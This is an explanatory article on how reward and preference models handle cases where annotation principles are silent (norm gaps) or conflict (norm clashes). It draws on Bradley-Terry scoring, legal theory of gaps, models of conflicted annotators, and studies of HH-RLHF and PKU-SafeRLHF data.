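# Norm gaps and norm clashes in reward and preference models

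## What norm gaps and norm clashes are, and how a preference score is made

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response, with higher scores for responses that people, or AI models standing in for them, would like better. It is trained on many thousands of comparisons in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and it learns to predict those picks. Developers then use its scores to train a chatbot from a language model that has already learned to predict text.

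A norm gap occurs when no stated standard for good replies (a principle such as "avoid harm" or "be helpful") gives a reason to prefer one reply over another. A norm clash occurs when there are real reasons to prefer each. Suppose a person asks a chatbot what to do about a headache. Two replies that give the same correct advice in slightly different words could be a norm gap. If one reply is "take an aspirin" and the other is "see a doctor", the comparison is a norm clash, because the first is more immediately useful and the second is more cautious. A reward model might give the two replies equal scores in both cases, although the cases have little in common except that neither has an obvious winner.

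### From a comparison to a score

A preference score starts with preference pairs, each consisting of one prompt and two candidate responses. An annotator, who may be a paid worker or an AI model, compares the responses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, annotators rank responses. Developers then combine the rankings where several people judged the same pair, train a reward model on the result, and use its scores to train the language model.

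Annotators get very different amounts of guidance. When OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and applied a soft cut-off to applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne objects that an annotator given instructions of this kind cannot tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or a private view of harm.

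AI annotators usually work from written principles, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a list of them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model draws one principle from the list for each judgement. So if "be helpful" favours the aspirin and "refer to experts" favours the doctor, the label may depend on which principle the model drew.

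The rating scale also affects what annotators can record. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert compares a 5-point scale, which has a tie in the middle, with the 8-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, which has no midpoint and so forces the annotator to lean one way. Lambert reports that almost everyone then reduces the answers to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected". An annotator who leans towards the aspirin after long hesitation therefore leaves the same record as one who picks it at a glance. Combining several annotators' answers can lose more information, since a majority vote turns a six-to-four split into a plain win, though developers can pass on the proportion instead.

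To get from labels to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of analysing paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden quality, and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two qualities:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, and the margin is r_A − r_B. A margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that an annotator picks A, a margin of 3 to 95%, and a margin of −1 to 27%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the margin unchanged, so a score on its own has no meaning.

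Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the chosen response. It is about 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. Each label therefore pushes the two scores apart, and only contrary labels on the same pair or similar ones push them back together. If six annotators in ten choose the aspirin, and the fit uses all ten labels, the best-fitting margin for that pair is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4; if only five choose it, the best-fitting margin is zero.

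A margin of zero therefore means the model predicts that annotators would pick each response half the time. The margin is a single number, so it doesn't also show the reason.

In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. In symbols, training maximises the average score minus λ × KL, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the new output probabilities have moved from the reference model's and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution to that problem has a simple form:

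odds of A over B after training = odds in the reference model × e^((r_A − r_B)/λ)

With a margin of zero, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. This seems fine for two wordings of the same advice, but in the example of the aspirin and the doctor, it means that the language model's earlier training determines the answer to a contested question by default. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the standard version keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

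### What can lie behind a level score

Buyl and colleagues give the most precise definitions. For a given preference pair, each principle gets a value of +1 if it favours one response, −1 if it favours the other and 0 if it favours neither. "Consensus" means that at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. "Conflict" means that at least two principles have opposite signs. "Indifference" means that every principle has a value of 0. The example of the aspirin and the doctor is their illustration of conflict, in which "be helpful" favours one response and "refer to experts" favours the other.

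Their conflict is the same as a norm clash, but their indifference covers more than a norm gap, because a principle can score zero in two ways. It may have no bearing on the difference between the responses, or it may apply and rate both the same, which is equal merit. "Take an aspirin" and "take an ibuprofen" plausibly have equal merit for an ordinary headache in a healthy adult. Accuracy matters to the choice between the two drugs, but it rates both answers equally. A new fact, such as an allergy to aspirin, would break the tie with no change to the principles. No fact about the headache would break the tie between "rest and drink some water" and "drink some water and rest", so somebody would have to add a principle about word order.

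This distinction is not perfectly sharp. Someone could argue that "be helpful" does apply to the two wordings and that they are equally helpful. Answering that objection requires a view of what the principle is for.

The two sides of a norm clash also need not be equally strong. Buyl and colleagues' definition counts one principle against twenty as a conflict, just like ten against ten, regardless of how strong each principle is. If the headache has come back every day for a month, most people would clearly prefer "see a doctor", although the aspirin still offers quicker relief. Only a clash between about equally strong reasons gives grounds to expect a level score.

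Two replies can also get equal scores because the annotators are divided. Buyl and colleagues imagine annotators who rank three principles for health advice (be accurate, refer to experts, reduce the patient's anxiety) in different orders and so prefer different replies. If equal numbers of annotators firmly prefer each reply, the best-fitting margin between the scores is zero, even though no annotator is undecided. A norm clash is a natural cause of such a split, but annotators can also disagree firmly over tone or phrasing that no principle covers.

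A torn annotator is one person who feels strong reasons for both options and cannot choose. The standard theory does not allow for this state. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that reward learning assumes complete preferences, meaning that given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Neither may be true of someone who sees no common scale for quick relief and medical caution. They point to representations that could allow for this, such as utilities that are vectors or intervals instead of single numbers.

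The last source is a lack of data. Suppose the headache began after the person took a drug that came to market after the annotators had finished. The principles may still be clear about this case, and every annotator might immediately say "see a doctor". But a reward model gives any text a score, and when it has had little relevant training, two scores can be close together or far apart by accident.

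| Case | Where the principles stand | What annotators would do | Headache example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm gap | None bears on the difference | Choose by taste or at random | "Rest and drink some water" or "drink some water and rest" |
| Equal merit | At least one applies and rates both alike | Choose either, until a new fact breaks the tie | Aspirin or ibuprofen |
| Norm clash | At least two favour different responses | Depends on how they weigh the principles | Aspirin or a doctor |
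| Divided annotators | Often on both sides, but not always | Choose firmly, and differently from one another | Half insist on the aspirin, half on the doctor |
| Torn annotator | Usually on both sides | One person cannot settle | Someone wants both quick relief and caution |
| Unfamiliar case | Anywhere, perhaps in full agreement | Perhaps agree at once | A reaction to a drug newer than the training data |

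The rows can overlap because they describe different things. Gap, equal merit and clash describe the principles, divided and torn describe people, and unfamiliarity describes the training data. For example, the aspirin-or-doctor pair could easily be a norm clash that divides one group of annotators and leaves a member of another group torn.

### Gaps and contradictions in law

Legal theorists worked on the same distinction long before reward models existed. The standard formal treatment is *Normative Systems* (1971), by the Argentine philosophers of law Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. They take a set of norms, a set of possible cases and a set of solutions, and check which solutions the norms attach to each case. Chiassoni (2021), in *Legal Gaps*, illustrates the method with two norms: citizens ought to pay an income tax, and farmers ought not to pay it. A citizen who does not farm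 has to pay, and a farmer who is not a citizen must not pay. A farmer who is a citizen falls under both norms, which is a contradiction, and a person who is neither falls under no norm, which is a gap.

A normative system contains a contradiction if it has both a norm that forbids an act and a norm that permits it, and a gap if it has neither. Ratti and Rodríguez show in *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems* that a system cannot have both defects with respect to the same act. Either defect leaves a judge without a usable answer, whether because the system has too many norms about the act or too few.

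Whether something counts as a gap also depends on which cases the norms ought to cover. Chiassoni points out that the person who is neither citizen nor farmer reveals a gap only if the tax rules were meant for such people. Similarly, if developers never meant their principles to govern word order in health advice, the lack of a principle about it is not a defect. Chiassoni also describes a related problem, the "gap of recognition", in which a norm exists but is too vague to classify the facts. For example, the principle "refer to experts" may well apply to the headache question, but it is unclear whether the reply "ask a pharmacist" satisfies it.

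Some jurists deny that true gaps exist, arguing that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that when no norm regulates what a defendant did, the law still covers the act negatively, as "legally non prohibited, and in this sense permitted". *Mind the (legal) gap* (Barca, 2020) sets out Alchourrón and Bulygin's answer, which distinguishes two meanings of "permitted". If it means only that no norm forbids the act, the principle is trivially true and closes no gap. If it means that some norm permits the act, the principle holds only in systems with a rule permitting whatever is not forbidden, and a system may lack one. Later critics, among them Manuel Atienza and Juan Ruiz Manero, reply that the distinction makes no practical difference, because a judge has to dismiss the claim against the defendant in either case. Barca is not persuaded that this makes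 even the rules for judges logically complete.

The reply from practice works well for courts, where dismissing the claim ends the matter, but it helps less with preference pairs. An annotator who knows that both wordings of the headache advice are permitted still has no reason to pick either, yet a forced choice requires picking one. At most, the closing rule turns a norm gap into a ruling that either reply is acceptable, which makes the gap hard to distinguish from a case where both replies are equally good.

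The other legal dispute is over what a decision-maker may do when the rules don't settle a case. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law*, argued that legal language has an uncertain fringe and that some cases are legally unregulated, leaving judges a "limited law-creating discretion". Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, rejected this view by separating weak discretion, in which a decision takes judgement, from strong discretion, in which no standard binds the decision-maker. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol has weak discretion, while one who may take any five has strong discretion. Dworkin argued that judges in hard cases have only weak discretion, because principles still bind them even if the rules have run out. Principles have weight, and two can conflict without either being invalid.

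*Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) defends Hart by arguing that Dworkin's strong sense of discretion does not fit what Hart was describing. That sense fits a sergeant whose lieutenant has left a choice open, but an appeal court following its own earlier decisions has no superior who could do so. Shiner concedes that Hart's talk of gaps and open areas invited the attack. Whether Hart or Dworkin is right hardly matters for preference data, because annotators meet both Hart's unregulated case, which resembles a norm gap, and Dworkin's hard case, which resembles a norm clash.

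Buyl and colleagues extend the parallel to AI training. They argue that a clash between principles calls for meaningful discretion, because the annotator's choice reveals which principle should take priority. When none of the principles gives a reason to prefer one option, the annotator's discretion is unconstrained, and the choice may be idiosyncratic or meaningless.

Norm gaps and norm clashes need different remedies. Developers can fill a gap with a new rule, or leave it to taste or chance. Filling it can take some thought. Chiassoni describes a law that grants paid parental leave to mothers and does not mention fathers, which a judge could extend to fathers by analogy or read as excluding them. A clash already has rules on both sides but lacks an order of priority or a judgement about the particular case. Some priorities can be absolute, like the European ban on torture, but free expression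 and public safety, for example, have to be weighed against each other each time. If a reward model's training treats a clash as a gap, nobody weighs the competing rules. Treating a gap as a clash may lead developers to mistake an arbitrary choice for a considered priority.

Developers also can't eliminate both problems simply by adding principles. Buyl and colleagues warn that adding principles reduces indifference but probably increases conflict, while narrowing them can reduce conflict but increase indifference. For example, a new principle favouring brevity would settle the choice between a short and a long wording of the same headache advice, but it would also count against every reply that takes an extra sentence to explain when a headache needs a doctor.

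## What a single score can and cannot record

Someone choosing between replies A and B can weigh the reasons for each separately. The margin between a reward model's two scores corresponds to the difference between those weights, so it can show which reply is ahead and by how much, but not whether the reasons on either side are strong. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) presents a formal model of how one person answers comparisons, based on this idea. Most of the paper's examples are decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney or which group of people a runaway trolley should spare, but the model also applies to prompts and responses.

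### Two sums instead of one score

In the model, a person holds several principles, which Flanigan and Si call priorities. Each principle has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a given preference pair, each principle also has a difference between −1 and 1, which is positive if it favours A, negative if it favours B and zero if it favours neither. The model adds up the two sides separately:

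evidence for A = sum of weight × difference, over the principles that favour A

evidence for B = sum of weight × size of difference, over the principles that favour B

net evidence = evidence for A − evidence for B

total evidence = evidence for A + evidence for B

Flanigan and Si call net evidence "decisiveness" and total evidence "valence". Two thresholds, one for each quantity, then determine which of four states the person is in:

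- **Indifferent:** total evidence is below the total threshold.
- **Prefers A:** total evidence reaches its threshold, and net evidence is at least the net threshold × total evidence.
- **Prefers B:** the same, with the net evidence pointing the other way.
- **Conflicted:** total evidence reaches its threshold, but net evidence is too small a share of it in either direction.

Most people would be indifferent if a trolley had to hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but they may well be conflicted if it had to hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers.

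The test for conflict is relative, which seems right, because a small lead is much less decisive when there is a lot to be said for the other side than when there is little. With a net threshold of 0.25, a person with enough total evidence is conflicted unless one side has at least five-thirds as much evidence as the other. Buyl and colleagues' definition of conflict, by contrast, ignores how strong each side is.

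Even the two sums together don't separate every case. Flanigan and Si give the example of a choice between saving two groups of three people. The principle "save as many people as possible" applies, but it rates the options equally, so it adds nothing to either sum, just like an irrelevant principle. Their indifferent state therefore includes both norm gaps and cases of equal merit. It also includes cases where the reasons are real but weak.

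### A worked example

Suppose a person has four principles for health advice, each with a weight of 0.25: avoid harm, refer to experts, be helpful, and reduce the patient's anxiety. Both thresholds are 0.25, as in Flanigan and Si's simulations.

For "rest and drink some water" against "drink some water and rest", all four differences are 0, so the net and total evidence are both 0 and the person is indifferent. If A is "see a doctor" and B is "take an aspirin", the principles of avoiding harm and referring to experts each favour A by 0.8, and the other two principles each favour B by 0.8. The evidence for each side is 2 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the net evidence is still 0, but the total is 0.8 and the person is conflicted. A Bradley-Terry model gives A a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

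The same thing happens when one side is ahead. If the headache has come back every day for a month, helpfulness may also favour the doctor, so that only the patient's anxiety favours the aspirin. With every difference still at 0.8, the net evidence is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the total is 0.8. A reply that is better than its rival by 0.4 on each of the four principles also has net evidence of 0.4, but the total is only 0.4 because nothing counts against the better reply.

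The table adds three more pairs. The percentages in its last column use a margin of ten times the net evidence, as do the simulations. A different multiplier would change the percentages, but pairs with equal net evidence would still have equal percentages.

| Differences on the four principles | Net evidence | Total evidence | State | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Indifferent | 50% |
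| 0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Conflicted | 50% |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Prefers A | 98% |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Prefers A | 98% |
| 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Indifferent | 73% |
| 0.8, −0.4, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Prefers A | 73% |
| 0.8, 0.8, −0.6, −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Conflicted | 73% |

The last three rows all have a margin of 1, but the person is in a different state in each. So a developer can't find the conflicted cases just by looking for margins near zero. The labels in the "State" column depend on the thresholds, but the net and total evidence don't. The value 0.25 is a convenient choice and wasn't measured from people.

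Only one of the two 98% results could reverse if the weights changed, and the margin doesn't show which. A reply that is better on every principle wins whatever the weights are. The three-to-one win reverses if the one principle that favors the other reply carries more than half of the total weight, as it might for a patient whose main problem is anxiety.

Flanigan and Si's model also predicts what people would answer if they could report conflict. With the same settings, a person facing the even clash would report conflict about 76% of the time and choose each reply about 12% of the time. In the gap, the person would always report indifference. They would report conflict about 12% of the time for the three-to-one win, and 4% of the time for the reply that is slightly better on everything. So the answers would record the information that the margin lacks, if people behaved like the model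 and the form let them report conflict and indifference.

### Why Bradley-Terry leaves out the total

Flanigan and Si prove that score-based models such as Bradley-Terry, which predict choices from the difference between two scores, are a special case of their own model. In that special case, both thresholds are zero, and the judgment of a case under each principle does not depend on what happens in any other case.

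The proof works in both directions. Given any set of scores, one can treat the score as the person's only principle and predict the same answers. Given several principles that meet the conditions, one can rate each response under each principle, multiply each rating by that principle's weight, and add the results to get a score. The difference between the scores of A and B then equals the net evidence. This difference does not record the total evidence, because contributions of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel in the difference but add 0.4 to the total.

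Setting the thresholds to zero removes indifference and conflict from the model. Any lead, however small, then counts as a preference, and hesitation can appear only as randomness in the answers.

This limit applies to a single score, and a whole dataset may contain more information. Ordinary preference data don't include ratings of every response on every principle, but a developer who already had those ratings could infer the weights from forced choices on many different pairs, then calculate both sums for any pair. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a learner given the ratings recovers the weights almost exactly when the simulated people answer as it assumes.

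The condition about other cases matters too, because some principles concern a pattern of decisions. Suppose an annotator who holds the principle "give men and women the same advice for the same symptoms" is comparing advice to take an aspirin with advice to see a doctor, for a man with a headache. The principle favours whichever advice the chatbot would give a woman with the same headache, but the annotator sees only the man's case. Flanigan and Si prove that when a principle is perfectly balanced in this way, answers to single comparisons look the same as if the person did not hold it, except that they may seem more or less noisy, so no amount of such data would show that the principle exists.

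A principle of this kind can look like either a gap or a clash. It adds no evidence for either reply if the annotator averages over what the chatbot might tell the woman, but adds equal evidence for both if the annotator considers the strongest case for each. Flanigan and Si's model allows both ways of thinking, and the net evidence is the same in both cases.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) also allow four answers (prefer one option, prefer the other, indifferent and incomparable), but they treat conflict differently. They score each option separately on each objective and require "incomparable" to be the most likely answer when large score differences favor opposite options, even if only one objective goes against the rest. If the differences were large enough, the three-to-one case would therefore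 count as incomparable in their model but as a preference for A in Flanigan and Si's. The models differ because Flanigan and Si assume that a person can weigh the principles on a common scale, which a torn person may lack.

Keeping the objectives separate also makes learning harder. The Bradley-Terry penalty is a convex function of the margin, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements has a penalty that is convex in the score differences.

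### What votes can reveal

The evidence so far concerns judgments within one person, but preference datasets combine many people's choices, often without recording who made which. Suppose 100 people each make one forced choice between A and B. The expected split is 50–50 if they all flip a coin, and the split is also 50–50 if 50 firmly prefer A and 50 firmly prefer B. The best-fitting margin for an even split is zero in either case.

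Annotators are normally a sample from a larger pool. If that pool is large and evenly divided, the split in a random sample of 100 varies just as much as the split in 100 coin flips, which often come out at 46–54 or so. The split would be 50–50 every time if the same 100 people voted each time, with 50 firmly on each side.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that each person prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference, and that people with no strict preference choose at random with equal odds when forced to pick. With one anonymous choice per person, the data then determine only the average lean towards A or B, not how much people firmly disagree or how many have no strict preference. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the possible explanations predict exactly the same votes. The result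 doesn't depend on Bradley-Terry. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, similarly find that comparison data encode a distribution of preferences for each pair, however those preferences came about.

Lopsided votes are ambiguous as well. A 70–30 vote for A could come from 70 people who firmly prefer A and 30 who firmly prefer B. It could also come from 40 people who firmly prefer A and 60 who have no preference and split evenly at random, or from 100 people who all lean slightly towards A and pick it 70% of the time. The best-fitting margin is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, in all three cases.

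Asking each person the same question twice separates many of them:

| What the 100 people are like | Expected votes for A | Expected number who switch when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| All flip a fair coin | 50 | 50 |
| 50 firmly prefer A, 50 firmly prefer B | 50 | 0 |
| Each picks A 70% of the time | 70 | 42 |
| 70 firmly prefer A, 30 firmly prefer B | 70 | 0 |
| 40 firmly prefer A, 60 flip a fair coin | 70 | 30 |

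Saravanan and colleagues show how to measure firm disagreement from such data by taking the chance that two different people give different answers and subtracting the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. The result is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the coin-flippers and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the firmly divided group. But firm disagreement needn't be about values. Two annotators may consistently disagree because they read the instructions differently.

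The method assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's views. That is a strong assumption for a hard and memorable question. A torn annotator who remembers picking the aspirin last week and picks it again to be consistent gives the same two answers as someone who firmly prefers it.

Repeating a question also doesn't show why someone answers at random, because an indifferent person and a torn person who both do so will switch equally often, however many times they are asked. A "no preference" button would show how many people have no strict preference, but it would still combine ties with cases where a person can't compare the options. Saravanan and colleagues prove that a separate button for each would distinguish them, provided that people report their state correctly.

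Undecided annotators may not break ties with a fair coin. Suppose 100 annotators are all torn between the aspirin and the doctor, and each has an 80% chance of choosing the doctor because it is the safer reply. The expected vote is 80–20 for the doctor, and the best-fitting margin is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. A reward model that fits the votes perfectly can therefore produce a confident score for an even clash. Saravanan and colleagues show that if we don't know how undecided people break ties, the votes don't determine even the average preference among people who have one.

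### Hidden types of annotator

People who disagree on one pair of responses usually disagree systematically on others. For example, some annotators may consistently favour caution, while others favour quick, practical answers. One might hope to identify these types from enough comparisons across enough prompts, even without knowing which annotator made each comparison.

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that this can fail even with infinitely many annotators if each compares only one pair of responses. They assume that a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as caution and brevity, and that choices follow Bradley-Terry given that person's weights. If half of the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, the expected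 split on every pair is 50–50, the same as if everyone chose at random.

Their remedy is to offer three responses, such as "take an aspirin", "ask a pharmacist" and "see a doctor", in order of increasing caution. If half of the annotators strongly favour caution and half strongly favour the opposite, nearly everyone picks the aspirin or the doctor. If the responses have caution values of −1, 0 and 1, and the two halves give caution weights of 3 and −3, the pharmacist gets about 5% of the choices, compared with a third if everyone chooses at random. Comparing any two of the responses alone would give a 50–50 split whether the annotators were divided in this way or choosing at random.

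Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that the whole distribution of types can be recovered even if each person chooses only once from three or more responses, provided three conditions hold. Extreme weights must be rare enough, the responses must vary enough on all the features, and the prompts and responses people see must not depend on their type. The proof covers only rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they leave other kinds as an open question.

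Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied two-way comparisons from the same person can identify that person's weights, so three-way choices aren't the only solution. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), therefore overstates the case when it describes rankings of three or more responses as necessary. However, the number of two-way comparisons must grow with the number of features, and a realistic reward model would have a very large number of features.

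Adding a third option helped only modestly in a simulated test. Three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, chose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy", and an algorithm sorted the simulated users into types and trained a language model for each type. Going from two options to three raised accuracy for the opposite personalities from 52% and 55% to 58% each, but lowered it for the third from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true types known reached 76% and 77% for the opposite pair. So types that can be identified in principle, with unlimited data, may still be hard to find in practice.

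Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, without information about the annotators, no method that minimises an average penalty over the data can reliably estimate how much the reward difference between two responses varies from person to person. This limit applies to reward-model training. Knowing how many annotators are of each type, such as those who favour caution, would also not show which of them found the choice difficult.

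### What the theory can't settle

These proofs assume a description of how people answer and derive what the answers could reveal. They can't show that the description is right. Experiments are needed to find out whether people who are torn choose at random, take the safe option or follow their most important principle, and whether people have anything like weights and thresholds at all. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that there are often several reasonable ways to express a verbal principle mathematically, and that even the person who holds the principle may not know which is right.

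The proofs also don't establish what a trained neural network will do. They give an evenly split pair a best-fitting margin of zero on the assumption that the model can set that pair's margin freely and has enough votes on it. In practice, a dataset may contain only one label for a pair, so the margin depends heavily on the labels for similar pairs. If the network treats a hard choice between the aspirin and the doctor as similar to many easy cases in which annotators preferred the doctor, it may score the doctor much higher. Only measurements of trained models can show how often this happens.

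The theorem on score-based models applies only to the final score, so a network's earlier stages might still respond differently to a gap and a clash. But the standard penalty depends only on the margin, so it doesn't directly reward the network for distinguishing the two.

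## Checking cases against written principles

Checking preference data against a written list of principles might distinguish a norm gap from a norm clash, which scores and votes can't do reliably. For each pair of responses in a dataset, the check records which response each principle favours. Buyl and colleagues did this for two large preference datasets, sorting the pairs into their three categories of consensus, conflict and indifference.

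### Sorting pairs with 21 principles

Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles its annotators followed, so Buyl and colleagues borrowed 21 statements from *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2024 project that gathered public views on how a chatbot should behave. Some are very broad, like being as helpful as possible, while others matter only occasionally, like never endorsing conspiracy theories. A few conflict with each other, such as one that puts the common good above individual preferences and rights and another that puts individual liberty above collective welfare.

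Buyl and colleagues used the 2,354 harmlessness test pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset. They left out the helpfulness pairs because those were more about style and correctness. They also evaluated on 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a Peking University dataset. Its annotators recorded separately which response was more helpful and which was safer. Another version of the dataset has a single overall label.

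OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged every pair under one principle at a time. Its instructions were to pick the response that clearly adhered more to the principle, or to answer "NA" if neither did or the principle was irrelevant. Language models sometimes favour whichever response comes first, so Buyl and colleagues asked each question in both orders and discarded the cases where the order changed the answer (0.7% on HH-RLHF and 3% on PKU-SafeRLHF).

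In one pair, a user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer. One reply offers to help fix the résumé. The other asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims. GPT-4o judged that the offer of help did better on "be helpful" and "be non-threatening", and that the question did better on "avoid professional advice" and "prioritize common good", so the pair is a conflict. The human annotator preferred the question.

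About 15–20% of pairs were conflicts, and the rest were either consensus or indifference. Each principle on its own was neutral in more than half of the pairs in both datasets. In methods like Anthropic's original Constitutional AI, the AI annotator works from one randomly drawn principle at a time. If the list of principles were like this one, most draws would give the annotator no clear reason to choose either response.

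Human annotators chose the response that the principles opposed in 28.9% of consensus pairs on HH-RLHF and 14.4% on PKU-SafeRLHF. Random choice would give 50%, so the HH-RLHF labels are slightly closer to random than to full agreement with the principles.

The HH-RLHF figure's standard error of 1.3 percentage points is about what 1,200 pairs would produce, which suggests that around half of the 2,354 pairs were consensus cases. That leaves roughly 30% as cases of indifference, in which no principle favoured either response.

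Buyl and colleagues call choices against a consensus "arbitrary", which seems too strong. An annotator may have followed a sensible standard that isn't among the 21 principles, such as clear writing, or GPT-4o may have misjudged the pair. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness labels went against the consensus more often than safety labels (20.0% vs. 14.0%). But annotators judging only helpfulness should sometimes pick a response that the safety principles oppose, so those choices aren't arbitrary.

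Reward models trained on these labels went against the consensus less often than the labels did. Buyl and colleagues' two reward models did so in 21.8% and 22.9% of consensus pairs on HH-RLHF, compared with 28.9% for the human labels. A plausible explanation is that a reward model can't learn choices that have no pattern, so training averages some of them out.

### Which principle wins a clash

When two principles favour different responses, the annotator's choice shows which one prevailed. Buyl and colleagues define the "supremacy" of one principle over another as the share of such pairs in which the annotator sided with it. They then summarise these shares by giving each principle a priority weight w:

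chance that principle c prevails over principle d = sigmoid(w_c − w_d)

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to principles instead of responses. A principle whose weight is 1 higher than another's should prevail in 73% of the clashes between them.

In HH-RLHF, the human annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" came last, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm. No principle won or lost all of its clashes.

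However, these weights don't isolate what each principle contributes. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user remarks that America will always have rich and poor people. The annotator preferred a reply about unequal opportunity, which five principles favoured, including "value human equality" and "support marginalized groups". Only "avoid professional advice" favoured the other reply, which asked whether the user thought social classes were inevitable. The method counts this choice as a win for each of the five principles, even if the annotator cared about only one. A principle can therefore get a high weight because it often favours the same reply as a more important principle.

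In the same pair, neither reply gives anything like professional advice, so "avoid professional advice" is at best a weak reason to prefer the question. The definition still counts the pair as a conflict because it ignores how strong each reason is. The 15–20% therefore includes an unknown number of pairs that most people would find easy to judge.

Buyl and colleagues also compare how human and model annotators rank the principles, using roughly the share of principle pairs that two annotators put in opposite orders. The reward models they trained differed from the human annotators by 14–21%. On HH-RLHF, language models trained with those reward models differed much more, by 71.2% for a Llama model and 43.9% for a Mistral model, and neither was measurably closer to the human annotators than before the training.

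That seems to show that the annotators' priorities did not carry over from the reward model to the language model, but the test is indirect, because Buyl and colleagues asked the language models which response was better and did not look at what they would write. The Llama model went against the consensus in about two thirds of cases, which is worse than chance, so it may have been bad at this kind of question.

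The study recorded only which response each reward model scored higher, not by how much. The results show that the models roughly learn how annotators resolve clashes. The results don't show whether the margin is smaller in a clash than in a consensus.

### How much the shares depend on the method

Buyl and colleagues' measure of indifference includes equal merit as well as norm gaps, because GPT-4o was instructed to answer "NA" if a principle was irrelevant, if it applied equally to both replies, or if one reply was slightly but not clearly better. The 30% estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on norm gaps than a count of them. To separate the cases, the judge would first have to decide whether the principle is relevant to the choice.

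The answer options can change the results a great deal. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models to choose between pairs of abstract values, but also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Each model gave one of these two neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A forced choice would have turned all of those answers into preferences. GPT-4o had a different task, but the finding suggests that another judge, or a differently worded "NA" option, could produce quite different shares.

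The shares also depend on the length of the list. If the judgements under the existing principles stay the same, adding a principle can turn indifference into consensus, or consensus into conflict, but never the reverse. A longer list therefore cannot raise the share of indifference or lower the share of conflict.

To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose each principle is neutral in 90% of pairs, favours the first response in 5% and favours the second in 5%, independently of the other principles.

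| Number of principles | Indifference | Consensus | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 37% | 4% |
| 10 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| 21 | 11% | 46% | 43% |
| 50 | 1% | 14% | 85% |

Real principles aren't independent. For example, "value human equality" and "respect human rights" will usually favour the same response, which makes conflict less common than the table shows. The general pattern would still hold, so the figure of 15–20% conflicting pairs describes two datasets as measured with one particular list.

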